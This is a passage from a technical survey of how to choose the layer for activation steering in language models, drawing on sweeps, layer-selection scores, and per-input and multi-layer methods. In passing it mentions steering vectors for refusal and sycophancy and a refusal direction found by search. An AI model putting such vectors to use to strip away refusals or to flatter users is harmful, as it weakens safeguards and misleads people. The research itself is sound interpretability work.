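A steering vector added at one layer can change direction almost completely as it passes through later layers and still have its intended effect. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors by reinforcement learning instead of computing them from activations. Training rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and adjusted only one vector at one layer, leaving the model itself unchanged. This gives an estimate of how much the best single vector at each layer can achieve. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27.

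| Where the vector acts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 14.3% |
| Layer 0 | 35.1% |
| Layer 14 | 40.0% |
| Layer 16 | 40.1% |
| Layer 22 | 35.5% |
| Layer 23 | 20.9% |
| Layer 24 | 21.1% |
| Layer 25 | 38.2% |
| Layer 26 | 36.9% |
| Layer 27 | 29.4% |
| Every layer, with a separate vector for each | 42.9% |
| Full retraining of the model | 43.8% |

Steering vectors worked best in the middle layers, but a vector at the first layer still achieved about 70 percent of the improvement from full retraining. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31, steering at layer 9 scored highest, at 24.7 percent, compared with 21.0 percent at layer 0 and 11.7 percent without steering.

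Sinii and colleagues measured the shift that each trained vector caused at every later layer of the Qwen model, and compared it with the vector trained for that later layer. The shift from the layer 14 vector had a cosine similarity of 0.53 with the vector trained for layer 15, but only 0.11 with the one for layer 20. Shifts from the first few layers were almost at right angles to the vectors trained for late layers. An early vector therefore doesn't work by turning into the vector trained for a later layer.

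The shifts also became less uniform across tokens. At the layer after the push, the shift was nearly the same for every token, with a similarity to the average shift of at least 0.8. In later layers, this similarity fell as low as about 0.3 before rising again at the end. Yet by the final layer, pushes made at any layer except the last had produced similar average shifts, with a similarity of at least 0.75 between any two.

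These results make it risky to conclude from a later probe that a change has lost its effect. A probe for the layer 0 vector at layer 20 would find almost no trace of it, although the vector had more than doubled the model's accuracy. The results also suggest that steering early is hard partly because of how the direction is chosen. Training can search for a direction that later layers turn into something useful, whereas a difference of means only records how the activations at one layer differ.

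### Recovery during the reply

A model can also return to the question after steering has changed its text. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday tasks while steering them towards an unrelated topic at every token. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability while being steered towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then gave a mostly relevant explanation.

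The model restarted and improved in this way in 3.8 percent of its replies. The rate was below 1 percent in four smaller models, and no model restarted in any of the 7,892 trials without steering. The measure counts only explicit restarts, so it would miss a reply that gradually returned to the question.

McKenzie and colleagues steered this 80-layer model at layer 33, although the feature directions came from an autoencoder trained on layer 50. They report higher-quality results and clearer self-correction at layer 33 than at layer 50. They suggest that steering earlier leaves more layers to process and perhaps correct the change. For Gemma-2-27B, they chose layer 22 over layer 34 because it produced more self-correction. If their explanation is right, it is a reason to steer later when the aim is a lasting change. But they chose both layers after seeing results and did not design the comparison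 to test the explanation.

A further experiment suggests that the off-topic text itself triggers much of the recovery. The researchers took the off-topic beginnings of steered replies and had the model continue them without steering. The model restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent while steering continued. The text alone can therefore make the model restart, without later layers detecting the added vector.

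After a restart, the model stayed on topic better than recent on-topic text alone would explain. Steered continuations scored 8.7 out of 100 for relevance with no text before them, 30.4 after a relevant passage of matched length, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The wording of the correction may be a stronger cue than an ordinary relevant passage, or the model may also counteract the steering internally. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

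### Why late changes have limited reach

No later layer transforms a vector added after the last layer, so it favours nearly the same tokens at every position. The last-layer vector that Sinii and colleagues trained for Qwen2.5-Math-7B works largely this way, mainly raising the probability that the reply begins with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt gave about three quarters of the vector's improvement. In the Llama model, the trained vector favoured "Step" as the first word.

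Even one remaining layer makes a considerable difference to a vector's effect. The vector at Qwen's second-to-last layer reached 36.9 percent, compared with 29.4 percent at the last. Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers let the vector bypass the final layer. When it bypassed only attention, over half of the improvement remained, so much of the improvement came through the feed-forward network. The vector also favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution", which may keep the model from ending its working too soon.

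Late layers also have little influence on how the model processes later tokens. Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at earlier positions in a text and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect on those positions, except for a few layers at the very top. The layers in the second half still mattered for predicting the next token.

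The experiment skipped layers instead of adding vectors, so it doesn't measure how far the effect of a vector added at a late layer would spread. It does suggest that adding a vector late at one position will mostly affect the next token. Engineers can compensate by adding the vector again at every new token, which may be why late steering can still change whole replies.

### Two conditions for a good layer

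The advice to steer in the middle layers is sound because steering requires that the concept already have a form that later layers respond to, and that enough computation remain to turn the change into suitable words. In early layers the concept tends not to have formed yet, and the last layers tend to leave too little computation. The formula that Wang and colleagues fitted to their emotion results combines these two requirements.

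How strict each condition is depends on the intervention. A difference of means requires the concept to be present already. A trained vector can work at earlier layers if later layers turn it into the right content, as the result at layer 0 shows. The amount of computation required also varies, since producing a single known token takes less than producing a truthful answer.

The conditions favour a range of layers, but a bad layer can still lie next to a good one. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, steering at layer 22 gave 35.5 percent accuracy, steering at layers 23 and 24 gave about 21 percent, and steering at layer 25 gave 38.2 percent. Sinii and colleagues traced the dip to the rescaling at the start of layer 25. A vector trained just after that step did about as well as the one trained at layer 25. The rescaling can't be the whole explanation, because changes made at earlier layers also pass through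 it, though only after other layers have transformed them. An engineer could not have predicted the dip from either condition, and one who tried only layer 23 would have concluded that steering barely works in this model.

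## How is the layer chosen in practice, and how good are the rules?

Most engineers choose a steering layer by steering at many layers, scoring the results and keeping the layer that works best. Others reuse a layer from earlier work, pick one near the middle, or rank the layers with a score that requires no steering.

### What well-known studies did

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) popularized steering with differences between activations. Its method, activation addition, needs only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". It subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for the other at a chosen layer, scales the result and adds it to the activations at the start of a new prompt. To compare layers, Turner and colleagues built a vector for weddings in GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, and checked how often the steered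 text contained wedding-related words. The vector worked even at the first layer. It was most effective at layer 6, where more than 90 percent of the steered texts contained such words, compared with about 2 percent without steering. Its effect declined at later layers.

Layer 6 is only an eighth of the way through the model. Yet the paper states that the middle layers work best, as earlier research had suggested, and another of its wedding experiments used layer 16. The usual search covered layers 6 to 24, so the best layer for weddings was at the lower edge of that range. The peak may come early because the vector comes from a single word. Adding it at an early layer, at the start of the prompt, may work much like inserting the word "weddings" there and letting later layers pass it on.

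*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single pair with many multiple-choice questions. Each question appears twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows a behaviour and once by the letter of the other answer. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations at the two letters. The paper tested seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), at every layer of two Llama 2 chat models. The effect was largest around layer 13 in the 7B model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model.

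In each model, steering peaks in about the same region for all seven behaviours. But all seven vectors came from questions in the same format, and the sweep scored the model's answers in that format too. The shared peak may therefore partly reflect where the model connects an answer letter with the answer's content, which makes it weaker evidence that each model has one best region for steering.

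Panickssery and colleagues also took the vector from layer 13 of the 7B model and added it at other layers. It worked even better at some earlier layers than at layer 13, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. Most sweeps add each vector only at the layer it came from, so they would miss such combinations.

Arditi and colleagues (2024) found the refusal vector through a similar search, computing candidate directions at different layers and token positions and using validation prompts to choose among them. For Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which a Claude model kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, Anthropic used a feature from a sparse autoencoder trained on a middle layer. Training such an autoencoder takes a lot of compute, so people mostly steer at the layer it was trained on.

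| Work | Model | Layer | Relative depth | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition, wedding words (2023) | GPT-2-XL, 48 layers | 6 | 0.13 | Sweep |
| Activation addition, predicting wedding text (2023) | GPT-2-XL, 48 layers | 16 | 0.33 | Tuning |
| Contrastive activation addition (2023) | Llama 2 7B Chat, 32 layers | 13 | 0.41 | Sweep |
| Contrastive activation addition (2023) | Llama 2 13B Chat, 40 layers | 14 or 15 | 0.35–0.38 | Sweep |
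| Golden Gate Claude (2024) | Claude 3 Sonnet | A middle layer | About 0.5 | Convenience: the autoencoder's layer |
| Ramp Labs' Steer | Gemma 3 27B, 62 layers | 41 | 0.66 | Sweep |

In the sweeps in the table, the best layer is anywhere from an eighth to two thirds of the way through the model. The studies differ in model, concept, method and scoring, so the table can't show which of these causes the spread. With a spread this wide, copying a relative depth from a well-known paper is risky.

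### The layer sweep

A sweep starts with pairs of examples, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't. The engineer runs them through the model, saves the activations at every layer, and computes a vector for each layer by subtracting the mean activation of one group from that of the other. This part takes little compute, because a single run gives the activations at all layers. The engineer then tests each layer in turn by adding its vector there, running a set of test prompts and scoring the output. The engineer picks the layer with the highest score, usually on condition that the text stays fluent.

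The work needed to compare layers depends mostly on how the outputs are scored. With multiple-choice questions, one pass through the model gives the probability of each answer, so even large sweeps are feasible. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) covers every layer of the 7B, 13B and 70B models, 152 layers in all. With free text, the model has to write a full reply to every prompt, and a person or another language model has to judge it. Testing 32 layers at five strengths on 100 prompts takes 16,000 replies. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues point out in *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis* that such judgments are costly and give only coarse feedback on what an intervention did.

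Many sweeps save compute by using one steering strength at every layer, which can favour the wrong layer. Panickssery and colleagues did this and warn that it may have skewed their results, because each layer may need its own strength. They first found the best layer with a constant multiplier and then varied the multiplier only at that layer, so they would have rejected a layer that needed twice that multiplier without testing it at that strength.

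In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore search for the layer and the strength together. Many combinations work about equally well for some concepts, but for others a small change in either setting ruins the result. Testing nine strengths at each of Gemma 3 27B's 62 layers would mean trying 558 combinations. The researchers instead gave each search 50 trials and used an optimisation method that chooses the next settings based on earlier results. It found good settings more reliably than a grid search with the same number of trials. They conclude that many concepts that seem impossible to steer with a single vector just need more trials to tune, and that studies which test every concept at the same layer can't distinguish these concepts from ones that a single vector can't steer.

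### Choosing and reporting on the same examples

Keeping the best of many noisy scores makes steering look better than it is. Suppose that a vector works equally well at all 32 layers of a model and that, at each layer, the engineer counts how many of 50 replies show the trait. If the true rate is 50 percent, the standard error of each score is about 7 percentage points:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.07$$

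If all 32 layers had a true success rate of 50 percent and their errors were independent, the highest score would on average be about 2.1 standard errors too high, or about 65 percent. The layer with that score would be no better than the others. In a real sweep the inflation is usually smaller, because the layers share the same test prompts and neighbouring layers behave alike.

The remedy is to use three separate sets of examples: one to compute the vectors, one to choose the layer, and one to measure the effect there. Panickssery and colleagues used separate examples to compute the vectors, but used the same 50 held-out questions per behaviour to compare layers and to measure the effects they report. Their reported effects at layer 13 are therefore probably somewhat too large. This bias is unlikely to explain the choice of layer, since noise would not make seven behaviours peak in nearly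 the same place.

### Scores that reward separation and agreement

Researchers can often test each layer on its own, but they can rarely test every combination, since a model with 32 layers has 4,960 different sets of three. This is the main reason they look for scores they can compute from saved activations without steering.

An early approach ranked layers by probe accuracy. *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) uses this ranking to intervene at the top few layers and reports that middle layers tend to work best. Later comparisons of reading and steering gave good reasons to distrust the ranking, and newer scores evaluate the steering vector itself. Billa's Linear Accessibility Profile, for example, tests whether the model's output map can already decode the answer.

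Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, add two quantities, discriminability and consistency. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the two activations in pair $i$, and $v$ the average of these differences, which is the steering vector. The score for a layer is

$$S = \underbrace{\frac{v^\top B\, v}{v^\top T\, v}}_{\text{discriminability}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(\delta_i, v)}_{\text{consistency}}$$

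Here $B$ describes the variation between the two groups and $T$ the total variation. The first term is close to 1 if the groups lie far apart along $v$ and each varies little internally. The second is close to 1 if nearly every pair differs in the direction of the average difference. A layer can score well on one term and badly on the other, for instance if all pairs differ in the same direction but the examples vary far more by topic.

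Robertson and colleagues use only agreement, but measure it at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. They call this prompt-boundary alignment:

$$A(\ell) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(\delta_i, \delta_j)$$

They computed alignment from 500 differences per concept, using five pairs of contrasting instructions and 100 questions. Steering at a suitable strength was more likely to work well in layers with high alignment, and the location of these layers varied widely between concepts. They steered with vectors averaged over the tokens of the reply, which worked better than vectors computed where alignment was best measured.

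When they limited the search to the 15 layers with the highest alignment, it needed 39.8 percent fewer trials on average to reach 95 percent of its best result. That target depends on each search's own best result, so a search that missed the best layer could reach a lower target sooner. The saving is still worthwhile because the restricted searches ended with results nearly as good as those over all layers. Alignment rules out unpromising layers, and the search chooses among the rest by testing them with steering.

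Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, use a simpler filter. They compute a difference of means at each layer and keep the one most similar on average to those at all other layers. Then they measure where the two groups' average activations, $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, lie along this common direction $d$, and steer only at layers where the two values have opposite signs:

$$(\mu_+^\top d)(\mu_-^\top d) < 0$$

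In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both values were near zero in early layers, had clearly opposite signs in the middle layers, and were less far apart in late layers. But the signs depend on where zero lies as well as on the distance between the groups. Values of −2 and 2 pass the test, while 4 and 8 fail it, although both pairs are 4 apart. The rule makes more sense for Dang and Ngo's method, which rotates activations around zero, than for adding a vector, which shifts both groups by the same amount wherever they start.

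Other scores also measure separation. Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues report in *Predictable Steering* that an index of how well the two groups separate along the steering direction reliably identifies the best layer. *REAL* trains a small autoencoder for each layer or attention head and measures how well its codes distinguish good replies from bad ones, but this training uses up some of the compute saved by avoiding a sweep.

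### A score that rewards disagreement

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, propose a score that favours almost the opposite property. They treat the difference for each pair of examples as a point and join all the points with the shortest possible tree. The layer's score is the total length of the tree's links $e$:

$$s = \sum_{e \in \mathrm{tree}} \lVert e \rVert$$

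Suppose three pairs have differences of 1, 2 and 6 along a single axis. The tree links 1 to 2 and 2 to 6, so its length is 5. Differences of 101, 102 and 106 give the same length, because only the distances between the points count. The score therefore does not depend directly on the average difference, which is the steering vector. The average affects the score only because the researchers first rescale the activations at each layer, which lowers the score if the two groups are far apart.

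A long tree means that the trait changes activations differently from one example to another. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the examples vary more while the average stays the same, their score rises and discriminability falls. This explains how the two rules can rank layers in opposite orders, but not why a single average vector should steer better at a layer with a longer tree. The researchers also warn that one long link may connect two separate clusters of examples. The link raises the score, even though the average falls between the clusters and represents neither. To help detect this, they report the longest link's share of the tree's length.

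The contradiction is strongest in a variant that first scales every difference to length 1. The tree is then long when the differences point in many directions, which is when consistency and prompt-boundary alignment tend to be low. Researchers have reported good results with both preferences, so none of these geometric properties is yet an established sign of a good layer.

### Eye movements and prompts as guides

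*CogSteer* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compares model layers with eye-tracking data, which record how long readers look at each word and when they go back. The researchers reduced each layer's vectors to one number per word and correlated these numbers with the eye movements. In GPT-2 models of three sizes and Llama 2 7B, the correlation peaked in the middle third of the layers, with a smaller peak in the last third. The researchers concluded that the middle third is the best region for changing meaning.

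However, the researchers chose the layer by performance on validation data, not by eye movements. They tried the layers in the middle third and kept the best one for each task, usually layer 19 of 36 in GPT-2 Large, layer 14 of 32 in Llama 2 7B, and layer 12 or 14 of 32 in Mistral 7B. They measured final performance on separate test data, which avoids the selection bias described above. But because they searched only the middle third, they can't show that the best layer is there, and Mistral's layer 12 is close to the lower edge of that range. They also trained small added networks at these layers instead of adding steering vectors, so the same layers may not be best for steering.

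Another possible guide is the effect of an ordinary instruction. A prompt that tells the model to flatter the user also changes its activations, and Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured that change layer by layer. They let the model write a reply $y$ with the instruction in the prompt. Then they ran the same reply with and without the instruction and subtracted:

$$\Delta_\ell = h_\ell(\text{instruction}, y) - h_\ell(\text{no instruction}, y)$$

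The result contains everything the instruction has contributed up to layer $\ell$. Heyman and Vandeputte compared how its size changed across layers with the layers chosen for persona vectors, a 2025 method by Chen and colleagues that builds steering vectors for character traits from contrasting instructions. In 8 of 9 cases, the prompt's effect levelled off near the chosen layer.

This makes sense if a steering vector has to replace the instruction. Heyman and Vandeputte note that a change at a single layer can fully reproduce a prompt's effect only if later layers take nothing more from the prompt. Before the effect levels off, later layers are still drawing information from the instruction, and a vector from that layer would lack it. The match is a promising basis for a rule, but a better test would be to choose layers this way for new traits and compare them with the best layers found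 by a sweep. The effect's direction can also keep changing while its size stays the same, as happens with trained steering vectors as they pass through the model.

### How much does careful selection gain?

Nguyen and colleagues compared several rules on five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The six tasks consist of yes-or-no questions about traits such as conscientiousness, self-improvement and forming alliances. For each task, the researchers computed the steering vectors and the scores from about 700 pairs of examples, then tested on 100 other questions. The table gives the average probability, in percent, of the answer that fits the trait when they steered at one layer.

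| Model | Unsteered | Random | Discriminability alone | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, directions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |
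| Average | 75.3 | 76.6 | 76.5 | 77.7 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

The random choice draws only from the middle third of the layers, so it represents the common advice to steer somewhere in the middle. Averaged over the five models, it gained 1.3 points over no steering, while TopoSteer gained 2.7 and LayerNavigator 2.4. About half of the benefit therefore came without any selection rule. Choosing layers by discriminability alone did no better than choosing a random middle layer, and on Qwen-3B it made the model worse than no steering. This conflicts with the report that a separability index reliably finds the best layer, although the index, models and tasks were different.

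On Llama-8B, the choice of rule mattered most clearly for the standard version of TopoSteer, which gained 5.8 points on average, compared with 2.4 for a random middle layer. Much of the random gain was luck, because the researchers drew only one layer per task, and the one drawn for the alliance task raised the score from 81.2 to 89.4. TopoSteer's advantage was larger on the other five tasks, where it gained 6.6 points on average and random layers gained 1.3.

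But on the alliance task, the lucky random draw from the middle third beat both rules. LayerNavigator reached 81.7 and TopoSteer 83.0, which was still more than six points below the randomly chosen layer. A sweep of that third would have included the better layer. The rules can help an engineer avoid a poor layer, but they may still miss much of what steering at a single layer can achieve.

On Qwen-32B, every method was within one point of the unsteered model, and results on Qwen-7B were similar. This is partly because the larger model already gave the fitting answer with a probability above 90 percent on three tasks. On the task about following a religion, it started at only 60.8 percent, and no rule raised this above 63.2. All the experiments used the same steering strength, so a higher strength might have revealed larger differences between layers. With this vector at this strength, though,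 looking for a better rule would have been wasted effort. An engineer can find this out with little work by testing a few middle layers first.

The directions-only variant has the highest average, but its lead comes from one model, Qwen-3B. Without that model, it and LayerNavigator are within 0.1 points of each other. On Qwen-3B, the variant chose the last of the 36 layers for all six tasks, so always using the last layer would have scored the same. The test may favour this choice because it scores a single word, "Yes" or "No", and a push at the last layer favours nearly the same word on every question. Some of the gain could therefore come from correcting a general tendency towards one answer instead of strengthening the trait.

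The overall verdict also depends on the variant. Nguyen and colleagues state that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons, which cover the five models with one, two or three layers steered at once. In their results, the directions-only variant won 10, while the standard version won seven, lost seven and tied one.

The same study also shows how much a result can improve when the selection method is chosen after the fact. The researchers tried many related scores, with up to seven distance measures and up to four numbers of layers, and for each model and task kept the combination that did best on the test questions. Chosen this way, their approach matched or beat LayerNavigator in 29 of 30 cases, by 4.0 points on average. They correctly call this an upper bound, since an engineer would need the test results in advance to make the same choices, and no single score or distance measure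 was best in every case.

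## Is one layer enough for every input?

A layer sweep selects one layer for a trait, and the engineer then steers at that layer for every prompt. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) point out in *Where to Steer* that steering at one layer takes less computation than steering at several, leaves fewer settings to tune, and avoids interactions between changes at different depths. A single change is also easier to study, because any difference in later layers must come from it. At a given strength, one added vector usually disturbs the model less than several.

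For broad traits, one layer often works. Gadgil and colleagues tested 13 traits, such as openness to experience and willingness to accept a new goal, with 1,000 multiple-choice questions each. They chose the best fixed layer for each trait and steered there with a difference-of-means vector. This moved the answer in the intended direction on 75 percent of the questions in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 83 percent in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. When the models wrote free text, GPT-5.5 rated the steered replies almost as fluent and coherent as the unsteered ones.

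On the remaining questions, steering did nothing or pushed the wrong way. Some of them might have responded at another layer.

### Two inputs that need different layers

To show that the best layer can depend on the input, Gadgil and colleagues constructed a very small model. It represents each token by two numbers, $a$ and $b$. Layer 1 holds the token's starting values, and layer 2 replaces negative values with zero. A score $u$ measures how well the result matches the desired behaviour. With their parameters filled in, it simplifies to

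$$u = 2a - 0.75\,b + 0.75\max(0,\, b-4) + 0.75\max(0,\, b-12) - 1$$

for the values of $a$ and $b$ after layer 2. Raising $a$ always helps. Raising $b$ from 0 to 4 lowers the score by 3, raising it from 4 to 12 changes nothing, and raising it further helps. The difference of means is (1, −6) at layer 1 and (1, 4) at layer 2.

| Input | $(a, b)$ at layer 1 | Unsteered score | Steered at layer 1 | Steered at layer 2 |
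|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, −8) | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| B | (0, 16) | −1 | −2 | 4 |

For input A, steering at layer 1 lowers $b$ from −8 to −14. Layer 2 turns either value into zero, so only the useful change in $a$ remains. Steering at layer 2 instead raises $b$ from 0 to 4, which worsens the score more than the change in $a$ improves it. For input B, steering at layer 1 lowers $b$ from 16 to 10, which worsens the score. Steering at layer 2 raises $b$ from 16 to 20, which improves it.

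The example depends on a score that falls and then rises. If the score were linear in the model's output, layer 2 would always be the better choice. Gadgil and colleagues consider a nonlinear score realistic because traits rarely correspond directly to next-token scores. Still, the example proves only that such inputs can exist. Finding out how common they are requires measurements on real models.

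### Predicting the layer from the prompt

On the multiple-choice questions, Gadgil and colleagues measured how strongly the model prefers the answer that shows the trait, $y_+$, over the one that does not, $y_-$:

$$m = \log p(y_+) - \log p(y_-)$$

They steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the values of $m$. They call the slope steerability, and it is high if increasing the strength reliably produces more of the trait.

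On average, the best layer for an individual question was 3.8 layers from the fixed layer in the Llama model (12 percent of its depth) and 6.5 layers from it in the Qwen model (16 percent). Using the best layer for every question would have raised steerability by an average of 55 percent in Llama and 86 percent in Qwen.

Those figures are upper limits. The best of 32 or 40 layers can never do worse than the fixed one, so some gain is guaranteed. Finding that layer also requires knowing which answer shows the trait, and the engineer doesn't know that for a new prompt.

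Gadgil and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the best layer from the prompt alone. For 40 percent of the questions, they tried steering at every layer, one at a time, and recorded which worked best. The network learned to predict that layer from the question's embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers produced by an OpenAI model. They left out layers that were never best for any training question, which reduced the options from 32 to about 24 in Llama and from 40 to about 35 in Qwen. They used half of the questions for testing. Collecting the data takes no more computation than an ordinary sweep, and training the network takes about a second.

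The table shows results for the difference of means and for a second method, which trains another network to compute a separate steering vector for each prompt.

| Vector | Layer | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Fixed | 1.259 | 1.493 |
| Difference of means | Predicted | 1.502 | 1.675 |
| Computed for each prompt | Fixed | 2.098 | 1.888 |
| Computed for each prompt | Predicted | 2.363 | 2.071 |

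With difference-of-means vectors, predicting the best layer for each input raised steerability by 19 percent in Llama and 12 percent in Qwen. These gains were roughly a third and a seventh of what perfect layer choices would have achieved. Adapting the vector to each prompt while keeping the layer fixed raised steerability more, by 67 percent in Llama and 26 percent in Qwen. An engineer who can adapt only one of the two would do better to adapt the vector.

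The network doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. On two free-text datasets it picked the best layer for a question only 40 to 45 percent of the time, but the second- and third-best layers also beat the fixed layer on average.

The strongest evidence against a fixed layer comes from a newer model, Qwen3-32B. With a difference-of-means vector at a fixed layer, steerability was 0.229 and 52 percent of answers moved in the intended direction. Predicting the layer raised these figures to 0.985 and 78 percent. But a vector computed for each prompt reached a steerability of 0.873 at a fixed layer, and predicting the layer as well raised this only to 0.982. A better vector could therefore solve much of what looked like a problem with the layer.

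### Several layers for each input

Gadgil and colleagues also steered at the two or three layers their network ranked highest. With difference-of-means vectors, adding a second layer raised steerability on the multiple-choice questions from 1.502 to 1.746 in Llama and from 1.675 to 2.094 in Qwen, and adding a third lowered it slightly. With vectors computed for each prompt, adding a second layer cut steerability roughly in half in both models. On free text, additional layers mostly helped. The researchers did not reduce the strength at each layer, so the total steering strength grew with every layer added, as it did in the emotion experiment that steered at four layers at once.

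Nelwan and Wicaksono studied the choice of several layers in more detail in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (August 2026). They used two 32-layer models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B, and yes-or-no questions about six traits. Whether "Yes" or "No" shows the trait depends on the question. A conscientious person would say yes to "I finish what I start" and no to "I often forget my duties".

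For each question, they tried all 4,960 sets of three layers and kept the set that most increased the probability of the answer showing the trait. They compared this with a greedy method that steers at each layer alone, measures the effect $m_\ell(x)$ on question $x$, and takes the $K$ layers with the largest effects:

$$S(x; K) = \underset{|S|=K}{\arg\max} \sum_{\ell \in S} m_\ell(x)$$

The greedy method, which needs 32 trials per question, did almost as well as the full search. Their results were statistically indistinguishable in 15 of 24 combinations of trait, model and strength setting, and never differed by more than about 2.6 percentage points.

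The greedy method would fail if some layers worked only in combination, but Nelwan and Wicaksono found almost no such effects. The layers that mattered were close together in the middle of the model, and their steering vectors pointed in similar directions, so one could largely replace another. Steering two layers together raised the probability by only a few thousandths more than the sum of their separate effects.

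Often, a third layer wasn't needed. The full search chose three layers, but on a third of the questions with room for improvement in Llama, and 61 percent in Aya, one of them was a layer at the bottom of the model that had no effect. When the third layer was a useful one in the middle, it raised the probability by 7 to 8 points.

Both methods score every candidate against the right answer, so neither can run on a new prompt. Nelwan and Wicaksono used predictions instead. A small network trained on the greedy method's measurements uses an embedding of the prompt to rank the layers. A classifier uses the same embedding to predict whether "Yes" or "No" shows the trait, and it was wrong on 3.4 percent of the test questions. The system then adds steering layers one at a time in order of rank, running the model briefly after each to check whether the predicted answer has become more likely. It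 stops when the improvement levels off or when "Yes" and "No" together lose too much probability, a sign that the output is breaking down. On average, it steered at 2.6 layers in Llama and 1.8 in Aya.

Where there was room for improvement, the predicted ranking with three layers achieved 93 percent of the full search's gain in Llama and 65 percent in Aya. The table compares the ranking with two sets of fixed layers on all questions, using the average probability, in percent, of the answer that shows the trait. One set comes from LayerNavigator's scores. The other consists of the layers with the largest average effect on the test questions themselves, so it has the benefit of hindsight.

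| Model | Layers steered | Fixed, LayerNavigator | Fixed, with hindsight | Predicted for each question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (78 unsteered) | 1 | 81 | 85 | 87 |
| | 2 | 85 | 86 | 92 |
| | 3 | 86 | 82 | 94 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B (87 unsteered) | 1 | 87 | 89 | 89 |
| | 2 | 88 | 90 | 90 |
| | 3 | 87 | 89 | 90 |

Predicting which single layer to use for each question gained only two points over the best fixed layer in Llama and nothing in Aya. The advantage in Llama grew with the number of layers, partly because the fixed set of layers performed worse as it got larger. When each method used its best number of layers, the difference was about eight points in Llama and still close to zero in Aya. Aya had less to gain because it already gave the right answer at least 99 percent probability on 80 percent of the questions.

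Different inputs may seem to need different layers partly because the vector is flawed. In Llama, wherever applying the vector at the fixed layers made the right answer less likely on "No" questions, it made the right answer roughly 10 to 19 points more likely on "Yes" questions. The vector seems to encode a bias towards the word "Yes" as well as the trait. Choosing layers for each question can work around that bias, but the choice might matter less with a less biased vector.

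Nelwan and Wicaksono tested whether individual questions matter beyond this by steering each one at the layers that were best for another question with the same right answer. A question's own best layers did better for every trait in both models. But the search had selected those layers because they scored highest on that question, so this result was almost guaranteed. The trained ranking's results on new questions are better evidence.

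On some questions, no choice of layers helped. Of the 206 questions on which the model strongly preferred the wrong answer, it kept that answer on 155 under every method.

### When more layers do damage

To measure damage to fluency, Nelwan and Wicaksono asked the steered model to explain its answer in 200 tokens. They used GPT-2 to calculate the text's perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts the text poorly. They counted a case as severe if steering raised perplexity by more than 100.

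Of the 942 severe cases, 915 came from one trait, the desire to create allies, in the Llama model at full strength. In that setting, the number grew from 30 with three layers to 261 with four and 624 with five. No other combination of trait, model and strength had more than 17.

That concentration suggests the total push matters more than the number of layers. Nelwan and Wicaksono also ran every test with the strength at each layer divided by $\sqrt{K}$, which reduces each push to 45 percent of full strength when there are five layers. The same trait in the same model then produced at most 17 severe cases. The stopping rule also helps. With it, the predicted ranking produced one severe case, compared with 227 for the fixed layers chosen with hindsight.

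Steering at too many layers can also reduce accuracy. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, using questions from 14 subjects and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 36 layers. They scaled neuron activations instead of adding a steering vector. For each subject and layer, they found the 500 feed-forward neurons with the highest average activation, then multiplied the activations of the top 100 by 1.5 and those of the other 400 by 1.2.

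On the validation questions, this raised accuracy at 21 of the 36 layers when they changed one layer at a time. The best was layer 18, with a gain of 1.17 percentage points. They then changed several layers together and measured accuracy on separate test questions:

| Layers changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.56% |
| All 36 | 29.41% |
| The 21 that helped individually | 32.92% |

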